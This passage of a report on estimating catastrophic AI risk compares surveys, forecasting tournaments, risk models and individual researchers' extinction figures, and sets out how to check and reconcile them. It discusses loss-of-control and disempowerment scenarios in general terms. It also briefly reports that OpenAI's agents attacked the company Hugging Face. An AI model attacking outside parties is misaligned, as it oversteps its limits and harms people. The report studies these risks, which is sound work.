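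Modelling all these links can add more uncertainty than it removes, because it requires an estimate of each link's strength, usually from the same experts. Many participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, and expected the field to rely on several simpler ones built on different assumptions. Two models might give very different estimates of the yearly damage but still show that the same defence would reduce it most.

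### Harms outside the models

Modelling nine scenarios out of 560 combinations leaves out most of the possibilities, even within cybersecurity. Participants in the workshop therefore suggested treating many current results as lower bounds, though a partial total is a lower bound only if the estimates it adds up are not too high. Such results can help someone choose between defences, but they cannot show that an AI system is safe, because the danger may lie in a scenario that nobody modelled.

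Murray and colleagues have tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks. They believe it would also work for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Jackson and colleagues limit their discussion to catastrophic misuse and parts of the loss-of-control problem. Loss of control has no baseline figure without AI to start from, so the third step of the method has to change.

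These models cannot estimate the risk of permanent disempowerment. They require an event that starts the sequence, a number of attempts per year and a measurable harm, and a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems over decades has none of these. Murray and colleagues do not claim to cover diffuse harms that build up over time. Their results therefore concern a different risk from Carlsmith's 5%, and a high or low estimate of cyber losses is little evidence for or against his figure.

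### Bands instead of point probabilities

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) offers a less precise alternative. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the actions it can take and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths from the system to possible harms and from harms back to the system. This search may find routes that a list of familiar attacks would miss, though Murray and colleagues warn that it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

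The assessors then rate each scenario's severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and its likelihood, using bands that each span orders of magnitude. A table combines the two ratings into one of ten risk levels. The UK's National Risk Register uses a similar grid to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

To estimate likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. With invented values of 80%, 10% and 5%, the result is 0.4%, which would fall in a band from 0.1% to 1%. If the last value were 10%, the result would be 0.8%, in the same band. Assessors could therefore agree on the band without settling whether the last value is 5% or 10%, which none of them can measure. Carlsmith's estimate, which moved between 1% and 10% with his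 mood, would fit well in a band that likewise spans a factor of ten.

Probability bands are harder to add up than point estimates. If an assessor reports only that five separate scenarios each fall in the band from 0.1% to 1%, their combined probability could be anywhere from about 0.5% to about 5%. Bands can also hide progress. A company that cuts a risk from 0.8% to 0.4% stays in the same band, while one that cuts it from 1.1% to 0.9% moves down a band after a smaller improvement.

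## Testing whether the estimates deserve trust

People who use a risk estimate need to know whether it is roughly right, but they can't wait for a catastrophe to find out, so researchers test estimates indirectly. They score forecasters on other questions whose outcomes are now known, and they check whether each person's answers are consistent with each other. They also run risk models on past years and compare the output with the records. A forecaster or model that fails such a test deserves less trust, but one that passes may still be badly wrong about extinction.

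### Forecasts with known outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

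| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did much better than the superforecasters on these four questions, but the two groups did about equally well over all 38. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For capturing carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' forecast was 60 times too high and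 the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. Experts may expect fast progress in their own field whatever the field is, and in AI that happened to be right.

The more closely the four AI results are linked, the less they count against the superforecasters. Multiplying the figures in each column gives about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, so four unrelated results would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four probably reflect the same general improvement in language models. If they count as one surprise, the ratio is closer to 24.6 to 9.7, or about 2.5 to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* raises the possibility that all the underestimates of AI since 2022 are one large correlated failure, after which forecasters might do better.

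Individual participants in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed current trends would continue. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. An algorithm that assumes no change gives every catastrophe a probability of zero, so until one happens, it will outscore any forecaster who gives catastrophes a higher probability.

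The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of the risks by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. We can't conclude from the scores whose long-range estimates to believe, or that both sides are equally credible. With only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, luck accounts for much of each person's score and could hide a moderate link. Karger and colleagues had warned before the tournament that good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

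### Misses since the tournament

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, members of LEAP, a standing forecasting panel, predicted the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A commenter on the post points out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous best models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the advance was smaller than the scores suggest.

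In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task an AI model would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He also looked at AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the source of the 10% median for extinction or disempowerment. The survey's median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems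 in about 2054. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof.

Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, describes extremely rapid progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a 2025 survey whose combined forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. The survey's forecasters already had fairly short timelines to human-level AI, so their success fits the general pattern that people who expected rapid progress have recently been more accurate.

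### Faster progress and higher risk

Someone who underestimated AI's abilities has not necessarily underestimated its danger. The probability of catastrophe depends on when powerful AI arrives and what happens afterwards, and benchmark scores are mainly evidence about when it arrives. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, although they gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all cognitive fields by then. Even if they attributed all of that risk to such AI, becoming certain it would arrive by 2100 would raise their estimate only to about 0.13%. To approach the concerned group's 20%, they would have to change their minds about what such AI would do.

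Faster AI progress affects risk estimates more over short periods. If a forecaster raises her estimate of the chance that powerful AI arrives by 2030 from 10% to 50%, her estimate of the risk from it by 2030 should rise fivefold, even if she thinks the technology is no more dangerous than before.

The misses also cast some doubt on the reasoning behind low risk estimates. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for the case at hand. Astral Codex Ten suggests that in AI this may work less well than reasoning from a big idea, such as the regular improvement of models as developers use more computing power. If a sceptic's low estimate rests on the same expectation of slow change that proved wrong about benchmarks, she should be less sure of that estimate.

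But expecting slow change has worked better for AI's effects on society. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. They did underestimate revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. A catastrophe requires AI to have huge effects outside a test, and forecasters' record on real-world effects is mixed. Forecasters' errors are a good reason to distrust very low estimates held with great confidence, but they don't show what the right figure is.

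### A year without a catastrophe

Each year that passes without a catastrophe is evidence that the risk is low, but very weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 0.1% and another at 1%, and an observer initially thinks that each is equally likely to be right. The first forecaster gave an uneventful year a probability of 99.9% and the second 99%. After one such year, the observer's probability that the first is right becomes

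0.999/(0.999 + 0.99) = 50.2%

If the yearly risk is constant, longer records look like this:

| Years without a catastrophe | Chance if the yearly risk is 0.1% | Chance if it is 1% | Observer's probability for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 50.2% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 52.3% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 60.5% | 61.1% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 71.2% |
| 325 | 72.2% | 3.8% | 95.0% |

An observer who starts out giving two forecasters equal odds of being right would need more than three centuries without a catastrophe to become 95% confident in the lower estimate, even if the other estimate is ten times higher. If she survived a catastrophe in the first year, her confidence in the higher estimate would rise from 50% to 91%.

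According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. The researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times to see how the outcomes change. This lets them check forecasts of how likely an outcome is if a player makes a particular decision. Such conditional forecasts matter most for policy, but they are very hard to check in real life because history can't be rerun. A forecaster who does well in Freeciv may not do well on AI policy.

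### Answers that have to fit together

Consistency tests check whether answers break the rules of probability. Researchers can apply them directly to estimates of extinction risk because the tests don't require known outcomes.

One test compares a direct estimate with a calculated one. Suppose a respondent gives a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2050, and a 20% chance of extinction by then if it does. Those answers imply at least a 10% chance of extinction by 2050. If she puts the total at 3%, at least one of her three answers is wrong. A total of 15% would be consistent, because extinction could also happen in other ways. For the same reason, Kokotajlo's direct estimate of 65% for Carlsmith's scenario was not necessarily a mistake, even though he got 44% by multiplying.

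Another test compares answers across time horizons. The risk cannot be lower over a longer period, and the differences between the answers also have to make sense. Someone who gives 10% for the next ten years and 10% for the next thirty implies that there will be no danger in the last twenty. LEAP's medians for a catastrophe under rapid progress were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If one person gave those answers, she would be estimating a yearly risk of about 0.2% until 2050 and half that afterwards. Those answers are consistent, but an interviewer could ask her why she expects the yearly risk to fall after 2050.

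A third check is whether respondents rate a specific risk as no more likely than the broader risk that includes it. AI Impacts' respondents failed this check as a group, because those asked specifically about loss of control gave higher estimates than those asked the broader question. Testing an individual is harder, because a respondent who sees both questions on one page will probably notice the conflict and fix it, and so pass without having had a settled opinion. Organisers learn more if they ask the questions weeks apart.

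Even a perfectly consistent forecaster may be wrong. One person can put the chance of extinction at one in a billion and another at 90%, and both can keep all their other answers consistent with that estimate. Consistency tests are useful mainly for finding answers that people have not thought through.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

Researchers can also ask someone the same question twice. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin then discussed it with him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and responses from 89 of them can be matched across both surveys. Respondents answered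 AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times. The less familiar people had been with the subject, the more likely they were to move up:

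| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

The shifts alone do not show that the first answers were careless, because it is reasonable to change one's mind after hearing new arguments. But people who know that a speaker will argue for one side should not expect to end up more worried than they began. If they expect to, they should give the higher figure at the start. The book's title told the audience what Soares would argue, and 29 people raised their estimates while only six lowered theirs. Those 29 may have found his case better than they expected. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. These explanations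 cannot be separated because the study had no comparison group that heard a sceptic for an hour. It also did not check whether the new answers lasted.

The audience also chose to attend a talk about human extinction, so the study can't be used to measure how worried the public is. The audience's mean estimate before the event was three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023, though the added instruction may explain some of the gap. The study suggests that a newcomer's estimate can easily move by 20 percentage points in an evening, which was the average change among the nine people in the first row whose estimates changed.

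People who have thought about AI for longer change their estimates less. Karger and colleagues found that four months of argument in the 2022 tournament barely moved either side. LEAP asked its members in 2025, and again nine months later, to rate how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of those who answered both times stayed within one level of their first answer. Stable estimates are more useful to a planner than ones that depend on a recent lecture, but they can still be wrong.

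### Running a model on past years

To back-test a model of cyberattacks, an analyst could give it only what was known at the end of 2023, have it estimate the losses for 2024, and compare the result with what happened. But nobody knows exactly what happened. Jackson and colleagues report that sources differ widely, above all on the damage, and that developers tend to publicise successes rather than failures. Many incident records omit which tools the attackers used, and the usual trackers of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI played a part.

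Suppose a model estimates 20 successful attacks in a year, and the records show five. If victims report between a tenth and a half of all attacks, the true number is between 10 and 50, so the model's estimate is consistent with the records, but estimates of 12 or 45 would be too. Incomplete records can be enough to reject a model that is wrong by a factor of a hundred, but not to determine which of several plausible models is best.

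A model can also get the right total for the wrong reasons. Suppose one model assumes 40 attempts with a 50% chance of success, and another assumes 400 attempts with a 5% chance. Both predict 20 successful attacks, but if AI made every attempt succeed, the first would predict 40 and the second 400. Analysts should therefore test each step for which they have data, an approach Jackson and colleagues call partial validation. They should also hold back some records while they build the model, because it is easy to design one that "predicts" events its designer already knows about.

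Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors, a 2020 model of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, shows that a well-structured model can still be far off. It compares the computing power such a system might need with the growth in computing power available to developers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of its disputed assumptions have held up, but its central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. That judgment relies on newer forecasts, which may also be wrong. An error in a growth rate can shift the date by many years. If developers needed a trillion times more effective computing power, they would take 30 years to get it at 2.5-fold growth a year, but only 17 years at fivefold growth.

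Cotra's critics could check computing power year by year, but there are no yearly data on the late steps of an extinction model, such as whether humanity recovers from a collapse. For such steps, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking the model's internal quality. An analyst can vary each input to see how much the result changes, or check whether the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers. A model that passes is less vulnerable to errors in its inputs, but its structure may still be wrong.

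### Two teams, one scenario

Two teams can look for structural errors by modelling the same scenario separately. In an invented example, both teams estimate the chance that an attack on a hospital's network succeeds. Team A assumes that attackers must get through an outer defence and then an inner one, and estimates 5%. Team B adds a second way past the outer defence, through a supplier, and estimates 19%.

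To find out why their results differ, each team can run its model with the other's inputs. Team A would also have to estimate the supplier route. Team A gives the outer defence a 10% chance of failing and the supplier route a 20% chance of working. Team B's estimates are 12% and 30%. Both teams give the inner defence a 50% chance of failing.

| | Team A's inputs | Team B's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's structure | 5% | 6% |
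| Team B's structure | 14% | 19% |

Swapping the structures roughly triples the results, whereas the inputs make fairly little difference. The teams should therefore stop arguing about percentages and find out whether attackers can get in through the supplier.

If the two teams had agreed, that would have been some evidence that they were right, though much weaker evidence if they had consulted the same experts or relied on the same benchmarks. Weather forecasters average rival models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Jackson and colleagues suggest something similar for AI risk, but a model of a catastrophe that has never happened has no track record from which to calculate its weight.

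Strengthening the inner defence first makes sense whichever team is right, so the hospital can act before the dispute is settled. Halving the inner defence's failure rate cuts Team A's estimate from 5% to 2.5% and Team B's from 19% to about 10%. Halving the outer defence's failure rate works equally well in Team A's model, but it only cuts Team B's estimate from 19% to 17%.

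## Comparing estimates when some are unpublished or only partly published

Two teams can swap inputs and structures only if each can see the other's model. Outsiders can see only part of the work behind most estimates of catastrophic AI risk, and how far they can compare the results depends on which part is missing.

| What is missing | Example | What a reader cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The number | A company rates the risk from its new model as "very low" | Compare the rating with anybody's percentage |
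| The method | Hubinger gives ">10%" without a calculation | Find the step she disagrees with |
| The individual answers | A panel publishes only its median | See whether the experts form two camps |
| Some people's answers | Respondents refuse to let the organisers publish theirs | Know what the whole group thinks |
| The whole study, for a time | A survey team takes almost two years to publish | Learn that the figures she is quoting are out of date |

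Organisers often have good reasons to withhold some information. For example, respondents may have agreed to take part only if nobody could identify them. The LEAP panel includes 20 people from five leading AI companies, or about four per company. If its organisers published answers by employer, colleagues could probably guess who had said what, and respondents would be more guarded next time. Leaving out the employer protects these people, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether company staff are more worried than academics.

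Security is a stronger reason to withhold details. A good model of a biological attack shows which steps stop most attackers, and that information could help someone plan an attack. If the modellers publish only a total, critics cannot tell which input is wrong. If they leave the scenario out, the published total will be too low, and the gap will be largest for the attacks that worry people most.

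Commercial interest is a worse reason for not publishing estimates. A company that releases its reassuring estimates and withholds the alarming ones will make its products look safe, even if every estimate was honest. Some people suspect the opposite, that talk of extinction is advertising. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews with current and former AI company staff, in which Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

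### The 2024 survey's delay

AI Impacts collected the answers to its latest survey in December 2024. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, posted in July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked other forum users for something newer than the 2023 survey. Grace replied two days later that the 2024 results "should be out soon". In her FAQ on the survey's methods, dated 31 October 2025 on the AI Impacts blog, she still described them as "coming soon". The results came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered.

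Grace's reply gave no reason for the wait. But in the FAQ, she partly blames the terse post that announced the 2022 results for misunderstandings of her surveys, and she says she wants to clear up those misunderstandings before the new results appear. Publishing quickly can also cause problems if critics then spend years faulting the survey team for things it didn't do.

In the meantime people had to use the 2023 figures. Traders on a prediction market had bet on whether the next survey's median for "extremely bad" outcomes would exceed 5%. One argued that the 2023 survey must count as the next one because nothing newer had appeared, and the question's creator promised to extend the deadline. The old median was more misleading than the old mean. A journalist who quoted the median in early 2026 would have given 5%, when the newest answers, still unpublished, had a median of 10%. The mean had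 changed little, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Old figures can also stay in use after new ones appear. When Kauk compared language models with researchers in November 2026, he still used the researchers' 2023 answers, so the models' median looked twice as high as the researchers'. The models' median equals the researchers' median in the 2024 survey.

Late publication can also make old answers look like a reaction to recent events. The 2024 results appeared in the month Coxon resigned, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, but the respondents had answered 19 months before the attack. Portfolio correctly presented the results as evidence that researchers' worry was not new. LEAP's figures need the same care. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article from September 2026, describes the summer's incidents and then offers the panel's forecasts as the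 best available attempt at an answer, although the panel had made them in late spring, before the incidents.

Like the 2024 survey, the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues was slow to appear. It took three years, and a member of that team, who posts as NoemiD, later promised results "a lot faster this time round" for two new surveys. By then others had begun to set the 2019 data aside. The post *2022 AI expert survey results* called much of it not directly comparable with AI Impacts' surveys because the team had reworded many questions. A member of the team replied that everyone who had also taken part in 2016 received exactly the same question both times. That part of the data therefore shows whether the same people changed their minds, which AI Impacts' surveys can't show because they mostly sampled new people.

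### The summit survey's 59 answers

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk and AI safety. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" They collected the answers in February and published those of the 59 people who agreed to publication. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

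These people are much more worried than the AI researchers in AI Impacts' surveys, which is not surprising, because someone who thinks the risk is negligible is unlikely to make a career of reducing it. Readers of the results also objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views, and that few critics of those views attended. One organiser accepted the first point for an event about existential risk, but said that the attendees still disagreed widely.

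The question does not mention AI, so the 25% covers every cause. One respondent thought that full extinction would be hard to cause and put most of the probability on indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Most attendees probably had AI in mind, but nobody can say how much of the 25% reflects risk from AI.

Their comments also show that they read "disempowerment" differently. One respondent put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if present-day humans were gone. A third counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive, and excluded a deliberate handover to successors who share those values.

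Suppose two respondents both give 5% to extinction, 10% to a world that AI systems run against human values, and 25% to a world that AI systems run in line with those values but where people can never take back control. The first counts all three outcomes and answers 40%. The second leaves out the last one and answers 15%. A reader would think they disagree sharply about AI, although they disagree only about what a word means.

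### How far hidden answers could move the result

The organisers acknowledged that publishing only some of the answers adds a second bias, on top of the one from the choice of attendees. They did not say how many people answered but refused publication. As an illustration, if 100 people had answered, 41 answers would be unpublished.

The median of 100 answers lies halfway between the 50th and 51st lowest. If all 41 hidden answers are below the published ones, these are the 9th and 10th lowest published answers. A quarter of the published answers are at or below 14%, so the true median would be 14% or less. If all 41 are above the published ones, the 50th and 51st lowest overall are the 50th and 51st lowest published answers. The 50th is at least 50%, and the 51st is at least 70% because nine respondents gave 70% or more, so the true median would be at least 60%.

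The same reasoning works for any survey. If *m* is the share of answers that are hidden, the true median lies between two positions in the published answers, counted as shares from the bottom:

(0.5 − *m*)/(1 − *m*) and 0.5/(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.41, these are about 15% and 85% of the way up. If only three of 62 answers were hidden, the true median would lie between the 28th and the 32nd of the 59 published answers, so the hidden answers would hardly matter. If half or more are hidden, the published answers put no limit on the true median. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace made a worst-case calculation of this kind for dropouts, but it cannot be extended to the 85% who never replied.

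The mean is lowest if every hidden answer is 0% and highest if every one is 100%. With 41 of 100 answers hidden, the mean could be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

The true mean is probably nowhere near these limits, because people with high estimates and people with low ones both had reasons to refuse publication. Someone who said 90% might not want an employer or funder to see it, and someone who said 2% might not want to look out of place among colleagues who said 30%. If the hidden answers averaged ten points less than the published ones, the overall mean would fall only from 34% to 30%. Still, the organisers could have let readers calculate the limits themselves, without revealing anyone's opinion, by also publishing the total number of people who answered.

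### Converting between time horizons

Estimates for different periods look easier to reconcile, because a formula exists. If the risk is the same every year and an estimate gives probability *p* over *t* years, the probability over *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*T*/*t*)

About 74 years remain until the end of 2100. Under this assumption, one figure of 10% has quite different meanings:

| "10%" refers to | Implied risk in the next ten years | Implied risk by 2100 |
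|---|---|---|
| The next ten years | 10% | 54% |
| The next thirty years | 3.5% | 23% |
| The period to 2100 | 1.4% | 10% |

The Los Angeles Times reported Hubinger's figure as covering ten years, so the first row would apply to him. But he has not said he expects a 54% risk by 2100, and the assumption behind the conversion is doubtful.

Any constant yearly risk of extinction, however small, would eventually make extinction certain, so an answer below 100% to a question without a time limit implies that the risk will not stay constant. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, researchers gave a mean of 14.4% for the next hundred years, and a separate group gave 16.2% with no time limit. At a constant rate, the second century alone would have added 12 points to the first figure. As a group, the researchers seem to think that almost all of the danger lies in the first hundred years.

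If the danger comes mainly from the first superintelligent systems, the risk will be concentrated in the years around their arrival, because afterwards humanity will either have lost control or have learned to keep it. Someone who holds this view and expects those systems soon can estimate the risk at 10% for the next ten years and 11% for the whole period to 2100. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 40 years away will give almost nothing for the next decade and far more for the fifth decade from now.

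The formula also fails when a forecaster is uncertain about the rate. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that AI poses a constant risk of 20% per decade and that it poses no risk at all. Her estimate for the next ten years is 10%, from which the formula would give 54% by 2100. Her actual estimate for 2100 is 40%, because the later decades add no risk in one of the two cases.

Without an assumption about the rate, an estimate of 10% over the next ten years implies only that the risk by 2100 is at least 10%. An estimate of 10% by 2100 implies only that the risk over the next ten years is at most 10%. These limits are weak, but they are enough for a few comparisons.

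### Individuals' figures

The formula can't be applied unless the speaker names a period. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. If he means the next ten years, that is a yearly risk of 6.7% at a constant rate. If he means the period to 2100, it is 0.9%, and if he means "ever", there is no yearly rate to calculate. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance that AI could lead to extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hubinger gives a similar figure for a ten-year period. If Nanda's has no time limit, he may be a good deal less worried than Hubinger.

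A more alarming forecast can be easier to use if it names a period and a condition. Suppose a researcher gives extinction a 70% chance within three years if there is no regulation or slowdown. A reader who puts the chance of regulation or a slowdown at 50% can work out that the scenario without either contributes 35 percentage points to the total risk. If three years pass without either and humanity survives, that is evidence against the forecast.

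Irving and Nanda both gave their figures in an interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research, described in SMARTmania. Palisade says in its FAQ that it has filmed 22 interviews and so far released 12, that it found people through its own contacts, that those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The series is useful for learning what particular people think and why, but the share of interviewees who expect disaster is weak evidence of what their colleagues expect.

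The same goes for lists of public statements. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey of 44 people, was surprised that its results were roughly the fourth highest of about 15 estimates, having expected a group of 44 to fall near the middle. People who announce a figure in public may differ from people who give one when asked, but with so few estimates the ranking may also be due to chance.

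### Ratings in words

Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", but Christiano gives no number. Most people would call either a 2% or a 40% risk of that meaningful, and "very near term" could mean one year or five.

AI developers also rate the risk from their own models in words such as "low" or "very low", without giving a probability. This is understandable, since a company that wrote "0.1%" would have to defend the figure and may have no good way to do so. But "very low" can cover very different probabilities, and the risk accumulates as more models are released. Suppose the industry releases 100 models over ten years and each is rated "very low". If that means a chance of one in a million per model, the chance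 of at least one catastrophe is 0.01%. If it means one in a thousand, and the risks are independent, the chance is 9.5%, close to the figure that caused alarm when Hubinger gave it.

A rating usually covers one existing model in its intended use, whereas Hubinger was talking about systems that don't exist yet. So a company can rate its current model's risk as very low while its researchers estimate a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, and both can be right.

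Letter grades cannot substitute for a probability either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, in which no AI company scored above D for its preparation against existential risks. These grades measure how well a company has prepared, so a company could receive a D even if the risk were tiny.

### The main estimates side by side

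Even estimates with a number, a date and a published method often concern different events. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it *affects* about 10% of humanity and recovery remains possible, so mass unemployment could qualify but extinction could not. LEAP's question requires 10% of humanity to *die*, and it includes extinction. Because both definitions use 10%, a careless reader could take them for the same threshold.

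| Estimate | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Who answered | Answers from | Published | Figure | Unpublished or never asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | None | 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | January 2024 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Share for extinction alone |
| AI Impacts | As above | None | None | Part of a sample of 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | September 2026 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Share for extinction alone |
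| Summit survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | None | 59 attendees | February 2026 | 2026 | Median 25%, mean 34% | Number and answers of those who refused publication |
| 2022 tournament | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | None | 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters | June to October 2022 | 2023 | Medians 3% and 0.38% | Final views of experts who dropped out |
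| LEAP | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress | Standing panel of experts | May and June 2026 | 2026 | Medians 2% (slow) and 10% (rapid) | Probabilities of the scenarios |
| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous AI capabilities cause, for instance, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | No additional measures against AI risks | Specialists from a panel of 272 | September to November 2025 | June 2026 | Mean 21.5% | Split between deaths and money |
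| Carlsmith | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2070 | None | The report's author | 2021 | 2021 | 5%, later over 10% | Premises behind the later figure |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Ten years | None stated | One researcher | September 2026 | September 2026 | Over 10% | Upper limit and method |
| Irving | Extinction | None | None stated | One researcher | 2026 | 2026 | About 50% | Horizon and method |

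Only the first two rows have the same outcome, horizon and condition, so readers can treat only the difference between those two figures as a change over time, after allowing for differences in who replied. LEAP's 10% for rapid progress and AI Impacts' median of 10% match by coincidence. LEAP's figure is the probability that a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 if progress is rapid, while AI Impacts' is the probability of extinction or disempowerment at any time, without assuming any scenario.

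A reader can sometimes still show that two people really disagree. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 3% for the period to 2100, and their question was slightly broader, since it allowed for up to 4,999 survivors. A longer period and a broader outcome should both produce a higher figure, so the differences between the questions can't explain why Hubinger's is higher. Hubinger is more worried than the typical expert in that tournament was, though four years of AI progress may explain part of the difference.

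The summit survey and AI Impacts' 2024 survey are harder to compare. The summit survey's deadline of 2100 should make its figure lower, but its question also covers causes other than AI, which should make it higher. Its median is two and a half times that of the AI Impacts survey, most likely because of the kind of people who attend the summit, though the table alone is not enough to rule out the broader question as the explanation.

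### What an estimate should disclose

Filling in such a table takes very little information from each estimate. At a minimum, whoever publishes one should give:

- the exact wording of the question, including the threshold of harm, the deadline and any condition;
- the date on which people answered, as well as the date of publication;
- how the organisers chose the people they asked, how many they asked, how many answered, and how many answers they are holding back;
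- the spread of the answers, and not only a median or a mean;
- for a model, the inputs and who supplied them, and for a personal guess, a sentence on what it rests on.

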